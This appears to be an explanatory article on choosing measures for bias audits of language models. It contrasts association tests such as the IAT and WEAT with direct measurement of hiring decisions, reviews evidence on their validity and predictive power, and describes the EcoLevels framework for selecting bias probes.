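# Interpretable and predictive association tests: choosing what a bias audit of a language model should measure

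## What association tests measure and what a bias audit asks of them

An association test scores how strongly a person, a text collection or a language model links social groups with attributes, such as women with family and men with career. The psychologists Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the best-known one, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in 1998 to study attitudes that people may be unable or unwilling to report. Computer scientists later adapted the idea to word statistics, and then to large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT. A bias audit has a more practical purpose, which is to examine whether a system treats people worse because of their gender, race or another group membership. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) notes that New York City requires such audits for automated employment decision tools, and that the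 European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high risk.

A test of a language model's associations may not predict how the model will evaluate people. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) contrasts two results on gender and work. In one study, language models consistently paired male names with historically male occupations and female names with historically female ones, such as John with surgeon and Emily with nurse. In the other, a model gave equivalent scores to men's and women's résumés of comparable quality. *Bias Transmission in Large Language Models* reports a similar contrast within a single model. OpenAI's GPT-4 strongly linked surgeon with male and nurse with female, yet evaluated information written by men and by women equally.

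Audits do not always find equal treatment, though. Auditors can express these results as a decision gap, the difference in a model's decisions between cases that are identical except for the group signal. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o's mean résumé scores for male and female names, all between 4.0 and 4.4, differed by 0.10 or less in each of ten occupational fields. Gao and colleagues had thirteen models decide whether to advance candidates to a phone screen, using 48,048 male–female pairs per model. Two models showed no gender gap, ten favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points, and the oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured men by 1.92 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), set in Japan, found that five models scored female-named candidates 0.16 points higher on average, with no significant difference for Llama 3.3. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found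 that women were 14.46% more likely to get the job than otherwise identical men.

Salary estimates show the opposite gap. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and found mean estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. The versions also differed in gendered wording (such as "decisive" against "empathetic"), so the gap is not purely a response to the candidate's gender. When they kept the wording the same on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. If these models pair surgeon with John as readily as GPT-4 does, an auditor cannot infer from that pairing even which gender their decisions favor.

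### How the Implicit Association Test works

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is a timed sorting task. Words or pictures appear one at a time on a screen, and the person presses a left or right key to categorize each one. Researchers infer associations from how much faster the person sorts when certain categories share a key, without asking for an opinion about men or women.

Epifania, Anselmi and Robusto (2020), in *DscoreApp*, lay out the standard seven blocks using flowers and insects. With gender and career in their place, the sequence looks like this:

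| Block | Purpose | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practice | Men | Women |
| 2 | Practice | Career | Family |
| 3 | First pairing, practice | Men + career | Women + family |
| 4 | First pairing, test | Men + career | Women + family |
| 5 | Practice with sides switched | Women | Men |
| 6 | Second pairing, practice | Women + career | Men + family |
| 7 | Second pairing, test | Women + career | Men + family |

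For someone who associates men with career, blocks 3 and 4 are congruent because the categories that share a key already go together in that person's mind. Blocks 6 and 7 are incongruent, and responses tend to slow down. Testers often reverse the order of the two pairings for half the participants so that they don't mistake the effect of practice with one pairing for an association.

The D score turns the slowdown into a number. Write M for the mean response time in a block and SD for the standard deviation (the typical spread) of all response times in the two blocks under comparison:

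D(practice) = (M₆ − M₃) / SD₃,₆

D(test) = (M₇ − M₄) / SD₄,₇

D = (D(practice) + D(test)) / 2

Suppose a person averages 700 milliseconds in block 3 and 820 in block 6, with a spread of 300. The practice part is 120/300 = 0.40. If the test blocks average 650 and 740 milliseconds with a spread of 250, the test part is 90/250 = 0.36, and D is the average of the two parts, 0.38. Under the guidelines that Epifania and colleagues take from the Project Implicit website, 0.15 is a slight effect, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one. Without dividing by the spread, people who respond slowly and erratically would tend to produce large differences for that reason alone. Scoring rules also add a time penalty for wrong answers.

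Even here, researchers disagree about how to interpret the score. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, interpret a zero on the race version as no preference between Black and White. Critics have placed the true neutral point about half a standard deviation higher, which would mean that the usual scoring overstates how many people show a preference for White people. Greenwald and colleagues respond with a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 respondents whose results fit a neutral point at zero. They also warn that people sort unfamiliar categories slowly, which can look like a negative attitude.

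### From response times to word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word based on the words that appear near it in text. The best-known study used vectors from GloVe, a method that counts which words occur near one another. These vectors had 300 numbers per word and were trained on about 840 billion words and word fragments from the web. Words that appear in similar surroundings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

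Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, a 2017 paper, put cosine similarity in the place of response time. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two equal-sized lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. In the gender-career version, X holds male names, Y female names, A career words and B family words. Each target word w gets a score:

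s(w, A, B) = mean similarity of w to the words in A − mean similarity of w to the words in B

A name with a mean similarity of 0.35 to the career words and 0.25 to the family words would have s = 0.10. The effect size then compares the two groups of names:

d = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y

Take two male names with s values of 0.10 and 0.14, and two female names with −0.02 and 0.02. The group means are 0.12 and 0, so the difference is 0.12. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.073, and d = 0.12/0.073 = 1.64. (This uses the sample formula, which divides the summed squares by three. Dividing by four gives 0.063 and raises d to 1.90, so with short lists an auditor should state which formula produced the score.)

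The effect size d measures how far apart the two groups of names are relative to the spread of all the names, so a large d, such as 1.64, need not mean a large raw difference in similarity. Multiplying or dividing every s value by ten leaves d at 1.64, because the numerator and the denominator change by the same factor. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) repeats this criticism from earlier work by Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst. The maximum d is 2.0, according to *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), a draft of the WEAT paper.

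Adding the same amount to every value also leaves d unchanged, and this has misled readers of real results. If all four s values in the example rise by 0.30, both male and female names lean towards career, but d is still 1.64. Wolfe and colleagues found such a case in the original WEAT results. In the test of young and old people's names against pleasant and unpleasant words, both sets of names are closer to the pleasant words, but the d of 1.21 is easily misread as showing that web text associates old people's names with unpleasantness. In the test of musical instruments and weapons, where d = 1.53, instruments are closer to the pleasant words and weapons to the unpleasant ones, as one would guess.

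The p-value comes from a permutation test. The test regroups the target words into two equal sets in every possible way, or in a large random sample of ways, and computes the share of regroupings that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The example's four names can be grouped in only six ways, so its p-value is 1/6, however large d is. The published gender-career test has eight names on each side, which can be grouped in 12,870 ways.

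Using the WEAT, Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every IAT finding they tried. The test of flowers and insects on pleasantness gave d = 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original IAT with 32 people. The test of male and female names with career and family gave 1.81, compared with 0.72 in an online IAT with about 39,000 participants. WEAT and IAT effect sizes are not directly comparable, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words. Its d is scaled by the spread across words, which contains no information about how people differ from one another, so these figures don't show that web text is two and a half times as stereotyped as the people who took the online test. The 2016 draft likens the WEAT result to an average over everyone who wrote the text, with no way to observe the individual writers.

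The method was harder to apply to later encoders such as Google's BERT, which compute a different vector for the same word in each sentence. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts each word into a bland template such as "This is Katie." and applies the WEAT formulas to the sentence vectors. On the gender-career test, averaged GloVe vectors gave d = 1.74 and BERT gave 0.08. May and colleagues did not conclude from the low figure that BERT was unbiased, because SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence. They also doubted that SEAT's findings would carry over to applications. The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), from Guo and Caliskan in 2021, returned to single words and treated the surrounding sentence as a source of random variation. Later prompt-based tests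 do not use vectors, which many commercial models do not expose. In the LLM Word Association Test, for example, a model assigns listed words to one of two group labels.

### Validity, reliability and harm

A construct is the thing a tester wants to measure, such as gender-occupation stereotyping, and construct validity is how well the score reflects it. Some SEAT results cast doubt on its construct validity. A test of whether a model links men with mathematics and women with art should agree with a test that replaces mathematics with science, because both contrast the same two kinds of discipline. For BERT, May and colleagues obtained p-values of 0.00001 on the first test and 0.14 on the second. For GPT, an early OpenAI model, the pattern was reversed, with p-values of 0.89 and 0.0001. They concluded that the word lists did not form coherent concepts for these encoders, a problem that a significant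 result from one test alone would not have revealed.

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a criterion, an outcome that the tester measures separately. In an example cited by Morehouse and colleagues, Kurdi and colleagues found that implicit attitudes towards Afrocentric hair predicted people's responses to a case of workplace discrimination over Black hair better than general anti-Black attitudes did. This illustrates what psychologists call the correspondence principle, that prediction improves when the test and criterion are equally general or equally specific. On this principle, a general "gender bias" score would be a poor choice for predicting how a model will rank applicants for one job.

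Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result on a fresh sample of items or runs. For the IAT, Greenwald and colleagues report an average internal consistency (agreement among parts of one sitting) of 0.80 and an average correlation between sittings of 0.50. They consider 0.50 adequate for comparing groups but too low for diagnosing an individual from one test. In one data set, averaging eight sittings raised this figure to 0.89. Low reliability also limits prediction. Under the standard model of measurement error, a test with a reliability of 0.50 can correlate at most about 0.71 (the square root of 0.50) with even a perfectly measured criterion. An audit can check the reliability of a language model test by repeating it with new names, new attribute words and new runs.

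Researchers also classify measures as intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic measures, such as the WEAT, use a model's internal representations, which in the WEAT's case are word vectors. Extrinsic measures, such as the callback gap that Gao and colleagues computed, use a model's behaviour in a task. Usage varies somewhat, and *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) uses "intrinsic biases" for those embedded in a pre-trained model before anyone adapts it to a particular job. Prompt-based association tests don't fit either category well, because they record what a model outputs, but an employer is unlikely to use a model to sort words into two lists.

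The last distinction is between allocational harm, an unfair distribution of opportunities or resources, and representational harm, a demeaning or stereotyped portrayal. The study by Keita and colleagues illustrates both. A lower salary estimate for the same work history would be allocational harm if an employer acted on it. The models' written recommendations also used more words about warmth and fewer about agency (drive, decisiveness) for the female versions of the résumés, which is a representational issue even where the pay is equal. Most of that difference in wording followed the gendered descriptors the researchers had put in the résumés, so in this experiment the models largely repeated a stereotype already in their input.

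### Two goals and three targets of prediction

An association test can serve two goals. An interpretable test is meant to produce a score that describes human attitudes or stereotypes carried in language. A predictive test is meant to forecast how a model will treat people in use. Wolfe and colleagues say explicitly that they designed their test for interpretation, not for predicting bias in applications, because they study human attitudes. The two goals call for different evidence. If a set of word lists reliably ranked ten models by their later decision gaps, a company choosing among them could use it even if nobody could explain why those words worked. The same lists would be of little use to a historian of stereotypes, who needs to know whether old names are close to unpleasant words or merely less close to pleasant ones, a detail that may make no difference to the forecast.

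"Predictive" is ambiguous, because an association score might predict human attitudes, social facts or a model's behavior. Evidence that it predicts one of these is not evidence that it predicts the others.

Association tests have a fairly good record on human attitudes. Morehouse and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Charlesworth and colleagues that found robust relationships between WEAT scores and people's implicit attitudes, but not their explicit ones. This is somewhat surprising because people choose their words consciously, so one might expect their text to reflect the attitudes they openly state.

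Association scores can also be compared with social facts. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupation words for their association with female as against male terms, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. For names that both men and women use, the correlation with the percentage of women among people with each name was 0.84. Such a score may reflect the fact that most nurses are women without reflecting any view about who ought to be a nurse. Later studies of language models therefore use data on both perceptions and employment. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) compares the occupations that models choose for each pronoun with people's ratings of how male or female a job seems, and then with US employment figures. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) pairs the same two kinds of data for 106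 occupations and converts the ratings, which run from 1 to 7, into percentages by subtracting one and dividing by six. A rating of 5.5 becomes a "male association" of 75%, which describes how people perceive the job and may be quite different from the share of men doing it.

Most audits are mainly concerned with how a model behaves, and early work relied on an assumption to connect word associations to behavior. The 2016 draft revisited a field experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, who had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés. They found that applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer than applicants with African American names and identical résumés. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested most of those names against pleasant and unpleasant words, assumed that nearness to "pleasant" could stand in for an interview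 invitation, and obtained d = 1.50. They were trying to explain the decisions of human employers, and no model screened a résumé.

Gao and colleagues later tested models that do make the screening decision, using names from the same experiment and others. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced candidates with White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often than identical candidates with Black-coded names. Of the thirteen newer models, nine significantly favoured the Black-coded names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. The word vectors and the screening decisions come from different systems, so comparing them cannot show how well a model's association score predicts that model's behaviour. An auditor has to measure both in the same model to find that out.

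## Why a test that explains human attitudes can fail to predict what a model does

Explaining and predicting are separate goals throughout statistics. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal theories, and predictive modelling as using them to forecast new observations. A researcher who wants to explain needs an equation whose terms stand for something, such as the effect of one construct on another. A forecaster needs small errors on new cases and may not mind if the terms mean little.

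The two goals can favour different equations even on the same data. The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias is the error from using the wrong equation, and variance is the error from estimating the equation on a limited sample. Researchers who want to explain something try above all to keep bias low. Forecasters try to keep total error low, so they will accept a slightly wrong equation if its estimates vary much less from sample to sample.

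Suppose an auditor wants to predict the decision gaps of several language models from two association scores, one for gender and career and one for gender and science, and suppose both scores really do matter. Each score has a standard deviation of 1, the two correlate at 0.8, the science score has a true coefficient of 0.2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. By a result that Shmueli reports, leaving out the science score improves the predictions on average whenever

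n × 0.2² × (1 − 0.8²) < 1²

where n is the number of language models. The left side is 0.0144n, so the shorter equation wins with up to 69 models. An auditor with 20 models would forecast better with an equation that is known to be false. A researcher asking whether gender-science associations matter would get the wrong answer from it.

Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, argue that psychologists have mostly pursued explanation without considering prediction as an alternative, and seldom test their equations on new people. In one of their examples, a regression with 20 weak predictors and 50 people appears, on average, to explain 45% of the variation in an outcome, but explains only 2% when applied to new people. They also describe a study that used behavioural, genetic and brain-imaging data from 692 adolescents to predict binge drinking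 two years later. Its predictions were at most 70% accurate, compared with 55% by chance. Asking the adolescents at 14 whether they smoked would have predicted their drinking almost as well, even though smoking explains little about why people drink.

Auditors can also mistake a predictive test for an explanation. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice warns against interpreting equations built for prediction as explanations, because their builders often deliberately bias them to make them stable. If an auditor searches thousands of words for the list that best predicts a model's decisions, that list may not describe any stereotype that people hold.

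### How associations and decisions come apart

A test of human attitudes has to keep its names and words fixed so that auditors can compare new scores with the published human results, but a predictive test needs items that match how the model will be used. For example, a hospital might screen nursing applicants with a language model. The standard contrast between career and family words has little to do with choosing among people who all have careers in nursing. An auditor would do better to use the applicants' own names and the qualities the hospital looks for, but could then no longer compare the score with the human gender-career results. Shmueli similarly notes that forecasters may prefer messy observations to "overly clean" experimental data if the messy ones better resemble the conditions of use.

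Research on people has often measured attitudes that don't closely match the judgement being predicted. In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) found studies that tried to predict judgements of guilt from general feelings towards ethnic groups, or from beliefs about the groups' economic standing. Under the correspondence principle, beliefs about how criminal or honest the groups are would have been a closer match.

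Safety training can also make a model's behavior differ from its associations. Developers first train a language model on large amounts of text, then on further examples and feedback that discourage offensive or discriminatory answers. The second stage can change the model's outputs in the situations it covers without necessarily removing what the model learned from the text. Morehouse and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues, in which models avoided giving answers to direct questions that would make them look biased, but showed bias when the researchers probed them indirectly. Asking only direct questions would miss the association, but an auditor who relied on a word-pairing task alone might expect biased decisions that safety training had already prevented.

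Such a model is only loosely comparable to a person who hides an attitude, because its word pairings are outputs too. Morehouse and colleagues point out that a model may have as much "control" over its pairings as over its direct answers. They also know of no strong evidence that bias passes reliably from one layer of a language model to the next, so measuring the vectors inside a model would not settle how it will behave either.

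A real task also contains evidence, which can outweigh an association. If a prompt asks whether "surgeon" goes with John or Emily, the model has little besides the association to go on, whereas a résumé contains dozens of relevant facts. A screening model might rate qualifications from 0 to 10, add 0.2 points for a male name and advance everyone who reaches 6. The name would then change the outcome only for candidates whose qualifications are worth at least 5.8 but less than 6. If candidates are spread evenly over the scale, that is 2% of them. If half the candidates are spread evenly between 5.5 and 6.5, it is 10%. No association score could show this fivefold difference, because the association is equally strong in both pools.

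Evidence does not always dilute an association, because it may carry the same stereotype, as the gendered descriptions in Keita and colleagues' résumés did.

Human attitude scores are often informative about populations, but an audit concerns one system. Caliskan and colleagues found that word associations closely matched women's share of each occupation, which is a pattern across an entire country. Similarly, a high average score on a race IAT might lead a researcher to expect larger racial disparities in a county's hospitals, but it would not identify the doctors who treat Black patients worse. Even if web text strongly links nursing with women, that does not determine how a particular model, given a particular prompt, will rate a male nurse.

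### How well the IAT predicts behaviour

Since 2000, psychologists have studied how well the IAT predicts behaviour. In a typical study, they give people the test, measure some behaviour separately and correlate the two. Three large meta-analyses have pooled the correlations from many of these studies and reached rather different averages.

The first, *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), by Greenwald, Poehlman, Uhlmann and Banaji, covered nine domains, including consumer choices, politics, drug use and race. IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgements and physiological responses. Self-reports did better overall, at 0.361, but for discrimination between Black and White people they averaged only 0.117, compared with 0.236 for the IAT. The result on race did much to support the idea that the IAT captures prejudice that people will not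 admit to.

Oswald and colleagues looked only at racial and ethnic discrimination and found a mean correlation of 0.14. They concluded that the IAT predicted no better than simple questionnaires. The correlation was 0.13 for judgements about other people, 0.13 for policy preferences and 0.14 for behaviour such as choosing a partner for a task. For subtle conduct, such as posture and facial expression, it was 0.07, which was indistinguishable from zero. The only high correlation, 0.42, was for brain activity, which is not behaviour towards other people, and it came from only eight samples.

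The third meta-analysis, by Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2019), covered behaviour towards many kinds of social groups, including those defined by gender, age, religion and illness. The team screened nearly 4,000 reports, requested necessary figures missing from 183 of them, and received the figures for 134. Replication Index, a blog critical of the IAT, gives the mean as 0.097, citing a 2020 review by Greenwald and Lai.

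| Meta-analysis | Behaviour covered | Evidence | Mean correlation with the IAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* | Nine domains | 184 samples, 14,900 people | 0.274 (0.236 for Black–White race) |
| Oswald and colleagues | Racial and ethnic discrimination | 86 samples, 17,470 people | 0.14 (0.15 for Black–White race) |
| Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues | Behaviour towards social groups | 217 reports in most analyses | 0.097 |

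The 0.274 includes consumer and political preferences, which explains part of the difference. *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) attributes most of the remaining gap between the first two to their rules for including correlations. The 2009 team included a correlation only if theory or the original researchers gave a reason to expect it. For example, they used an IAT linking race with athletics and academics to predict judgements about a Black person's academic involvement, but would not use a general test of racial preference for that purpose. Oswald and colleagues included any correlation whose criterion arguably measured discrimination.

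The choice of rule made a large difference. The 100 correlations identical in both data sets averaged 0.259, while 52 included only under the broader rule averaged 0.025. Many of the unexpected correlations concerned how people treated White people alone, which a racial preference for White over Black people need not affect. When Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek applied the 2009 criteria to the data of Oswald and colleagues, the average correlation for Black–White race rose from 0.148 to 0.204. They also recombined some samples whose division into subgroups had further lowered the average.

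Both rules are valid, and an auditor can learn from each. The strict rule gives an idea of what a well-matched test can achieve, if researchers fixed their expectations before seeing the results. The broad rule is closer to the situation of someone who takes a ready-made test and hopes it will predict whatever matters.

Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues were also lenient about which studies they included, and even kept one relating racial attitudes to tobacco use. They regard any single average as misleading because the results vary so much. They would expect the true correlation in a new setting to fall between −0.14 and 0.32 nine times out of ten (a 90% prediction interval), so in some settings people with more biased scores may discriminate slightly less. After correcting for measurement error, they found that the IAT and self-reports together predicted behavior slightly better than either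 did alone.

A correlation of 0.14 means that, if scores and behaviour both follow bell curves, about 54 or 55 of every 100 people with above-average IAT scores will also be above average in discriminating, compared with 50 by chance. Oswald and colleagues concluded that "the IAT provides little insight into who will discriminate against whom". Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek reply that small effects can matter to society when they affect many people at once, or the same person repeatedly. *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015), a response from Oswald's team, maintains that all the meta-analyses agree that the IAT is not a good predictor of discrimination. Both sides have disclosed outside interests. Greenwald and Nosek were officers of Project Implicit, a nonprofit organisation that develops such tests, and three of Oswald's team were consultants for a company offering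 services related to legal uses of research on prejudice.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because a weak predictor of individual conduct could still reflect a cause that does great harm in total. But the argument from scale holds only if such a cause exists, and Replication Index objects that a correlation with a test score does not show that it does.

### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

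If the associations behind IAT scores cause discrimination, weakening them should reduce it. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants to test this. They used network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures that were never tested against each other if both were tested against a third condition. Procedures that trained people to associate concepts, gave them goals or taxed their mental resources changed implicit scores the most, though the effects were often below 0.30 standard deviations. The procedures generally produced only trivial changes in behaviour, and the changes in scores did not account for them.

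This is evidence against using a lower score as proof of better conduct, but weaker evidence that associations have no effect. Suppose the correlation of 0.14 is entirely causal and a procedure shifts scores by 0.30 standard deviations. The expected change in behaviour is 0.30 × 0.14 = 0.04 standard deviations, or about 0.08 after allowing for a test reliability of 0.50. A single experiment would need roughly 2,200 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting even the larger figure, and the studies averaged 178 people in total. Pooling the studies makes up for some of this, but not for the fact that most of them used short, single-session procedures. Calvin Lai, one of the researchers, notes in Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?* that the participants were mostly university students and that the available studies cannot distinguish between the possible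 explanations.

### The bias of crowds

Morehouse and colleagues cite work by Hannay and Payne showing that the average IAT score of a county or state often predicts important outcomes more strongly than individual scores do. In 2017, Payne and colleagues proposed an explanation, known as the bias of crowds, in which an IAT score mainly reflects associations that a person's surroundings bring to mind, and to a lesser extent a lasting trait of the person. On this view, one person's score changes from day to day, but the average over thousands of people reflects the surroundings they share.

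Individual scores do change a good deal. Replication Index's *defund implicit bias research* (2020) cites a study of several hundred people, tested again within a few days, in which the correlations between sittings were only 0.22 to 0.30. Averaging removes much of this instability. If p is the share of the variation in individual scores that lies between counties, and each county has k people, the reliability of the county averages is

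k × p / (1 + (k − 1) × p)

Even if only 1% of the variation lies between counties, the reliability of county averages is 0.50 with 100 people per county and 0.91 with 1,000. A test that is nearly useless for comparing two people could therefore rank counties quite well.

One objection to the theory is that averaging cancels noise from any source, so a lasting personal attitude that the test measures badly would also produce weak individual correlations and strong regional ones. Replication Index cites studies lasting several years in which the reliable part of IAT scores was highly stable, which fits a personal trait better than changing surroundings. But surroundings can also be stable for years, so the finding is not decisive.

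Another weakness of regional correlations is that counties differ in many ways besides attitudes, such as income and segregation. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Rae, Newheiser and Olson in which more racially diverse regions had higher race bias. If diversity also affects hospitals or schools, a county's average bias score could predict unequal outcomes in them even if no one's associations caused those outcomes.

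### What carries over to language models

A language model learns from text by an enormous number of writers, so its association score is more like a regional average than one person's IAT score. For this reason, Morehouse and colleagues argue that the human distinction between socially shared implicit beliefs and individual explicit ones makes little sense for a model. But association scores may not predict a model's decisions as well as county averages predict county outcomes. The people who live in a county produce many of its outcomes, whereas the writers of the training text do not screen the résumés. The model does, and its decisions also depend on its safety training and the evidence in each application.

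Noisy individual scores are only partly a problem for language models. An auditor can run a test on a model thousands of times, which is hardly practical with a person, so variation between runs need not weaken the test's correlation with behavior as it does for the IAT. But more runs only make the score more precise, and they don't correct for a badly chosen word list.

Auditors also have far fewer subjects than psychologists do. Oswald and colleagues had data on more than 17,000 people, while Gao and colleagues' study of newer hiring models covered thirteen models. If association scores and decision gaps were unrelated, 95% of samples of thirteen independent models would give correlations between about −0.55 and 0.55. Models from the same developer are hardly independent, which increases the uncertainty.

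As with attempts to change people's IAT scores, changing a model's associations may not change its decisions. If a developer retrains a model and it stops pairing women with family, the auditor still has to measure its decisions before and after the change to find out whether the decision gap has narrowed.

The argument about small effects is, if anything, stronger for models than for people. Recruiters' different leanings partly offset one another, but employers using the same model with similar prompts may all apply the same leaning. If 50,000 applicants had Black-coded names, the racial gap of 2.12 percentage points that Gao and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5-turbo would mean about 1,060 fewer phone screens for them. But this calculation uses a measured gap in decisions, and an association score could not replace that measurement without evidence that the score predicts the gap.

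Evidence that a test predicts a model's behaviour would also have to come from a task similar to the one being audited. Results for the IAT vary widely, which is a reason not to expect a single figure for how well a test predicts behaviour in general. A test that predicts gaps in résumé scores may fail to predict gaps in salary estimates, where the gender gap has tended to be in the opposite direction.

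## Deciding which claim the audit must support

An auditor can avoid many of these mismatches by writing down the claim the audit should support before choosing a test. "This model is biased against women" is a poor choice because almost any test could seem to support it. A better claim for the hospital that screens nursing applicants would specify the decision, the groups and the comparison: "Given our prompt and two otherwise identical applications, this model is as likely to advance a man as a woman."

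The auditor also has to decide what counts as a good result. Suppose 90% of a country's nurses are women, and a model that writes short stories makes 90% of its fictional nurses women. An auditor who wants the model to reflect the workforce would pass it, while one who wants no link between gender and occupation would fail it. If the model made 99% of its nurses women, it would fail by both standards. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) observes that many researchers choose the no-link standard, but usually leave readers to infer this from the test's design.

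### Choosing a test with EcoLevels

Morehouse and colleagues propose a framework called EcoLevels for choosing among bias tests, which they call probes. It sorts them into three levels:

- **Associations** are links that researchers assume persist across tasks, such as a tendency to pair surgeon with male names.
- **Task-dependent decisions** are answers to a defined but artificial question. One test describes a girl and a boy who stay behind after a maths class, and asks which of them is bad at maths.
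- **Naturalistic output** is what a model produces when the prompt resembles a real user's request, for example to write a cover letter or rate a résumé.

The boundary between association tests and task-dependent decisions is blurry. Completing "My friend is a computer programmer, and" counts as an association test because the task is only implied. If the model were instructed to finish the sentence with a rhyme, the completion would become a task-dependent decision.

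The framework's main criterion is ecological validity, which here means how closely a test resembles the task in the research question. A test's ecological validity therefore depends on the question. WinoBias, for example, checks whether a model resolves pronouns in line with occupational stereotypes. It suits a study of pronoun resolution, even if its sentences look artificial, but it suits a study of hiring poorly because its task bears little resemblance to hiring.

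The auditor selects tests in four steps, first setting the scope (one social category or several, one domain or many) and then writing a well-defined research question. In the third step, the auditor identifies the intended implications by deciding between the two goals of association testing, which are to explore bias in the underlying data and to highlight risks in the real world. Finally, the auditor picks tests that fit the scope and implications and have strong ecological validity.

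Morehouse and colleagues choose from the same 24 tests of gender bias for each of two questions. One is whether language models systematically link occupations with gender. This question calls for association tests, and 12 of the 24 are of that kind. Removing sentence completion and tests that add personality traits leaves six, from which they choose two. One is WinoGender, in which the model picks a pronoun for a person in a sentence about two occupations. The other is the LLM Word Association Test, which they list as "LLM Implicit Bias". Both let the auditor control which occupations appear.

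The other question is whether language models can systematically disadvantage certain job candidates. Answering it requires tests of naturalistic output, which leaves seven. Excluding the tests on dialogue and biographies leaves five, and excluding reference letters as well leaves four. These cover interview answers, cover letters and résumés.

Earlier studies that used the two short lists found strong gender bias with association tests but no significant bias with cover letters and résumés. Morehouse and colleagues suggest that developers may have targeted hiring tasks in safety training.

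This example is a good argument for choosing the question first, but it is not a controlled comparison. The studies used different models, and one of the two association results comes from WinoBias, which was not on the final list. Newer evidence also complicates the conclusion about hiring, since ten of the thirteen models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women. A few tests that find no bias cannot show that language models are unable to disadvantage candidates, so an auditor needs to ask a narrower question about one model and one use.

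EcoLevels also makes predictions that its creators have not yet tested. One is that, within a model, results from tests at the same level will correlate more strongly than results from tests at different levels. If so, a word-pairing score would predict other word-pairing scores better than it would predict hiring decisions.

### How specific the test should be

The correspondence principle, set out by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in 1977, suggests that a narrow claim needs a narrow test. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* (Kurdi, Carroll and Banaji, 2021) examined whether this holds for the IAT. The study used the real case of Chastity Jones, a Black woman who lost a job offer in Alabama because she would not cut off her dreadlocks. Participants rated how much they agreed with her or the company. They also took an IAT on straight and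 curly hair, illustrated with drawings of Black women, and in the later studies a general race IAT as well. If the principle holds, the hair test should predict their views of the case better than the race test.

In the first study, of 507 White Americans, a hair score one standard deviation higher went with 0.12 standard deviations more support for the company, with the other measures held constant. The figure for the race test was 0.09. Only the hair result was statistically significant, but the two figures are almost the same, and a difference in significance does not show that the two differ. In a larger study of 978 White Americans, with the analysis planned in advance, the figures were 0.12 and 0.10, both significant. When Kurdi and colleagues pooled their data, they found no significant difference between the tests (p = 0.61). Morehouse and colleagues overstate the result when they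 cite this work as showing that hair attitudes were the stronger predictor.

Direct questions about how dreadlocks and afros make women look predicted the legal ratings much better than either IAT, with coefficients of 0.37 to 0.43. These questions were also highly specific, so the result could count in favour of the principle, but their format resembled that of the legal ratings, which may have inflated the relationship. Among Black participants in the last study, neither IAT significantly predicted views of the case.

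Kurdi and colleagues don't reject the principle. Hair may be so central to how people picture Black women that the two tests could not differ much, and a test using "professional" and "unprofessional" might have done better than one using good and bad words. The principle is a reasonable way for an auditor to decide which tests to try, but the auditor still needs to check whether the specific test predicts better than a general one on the same set of decisions.

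### When to test associations and when to test the use

If a model has one known use, it is usually best to test that use directly. Morehouse and colleagues, who defend association tests, accept that this is reasonable. A nursing applicant never sees the model's word pairings but may be turned away because of its decision. A direct test also captures the effects of the prompt, the evidence in the applications and safety training, so the auditor doesn't need a theory of how these interact with associations.

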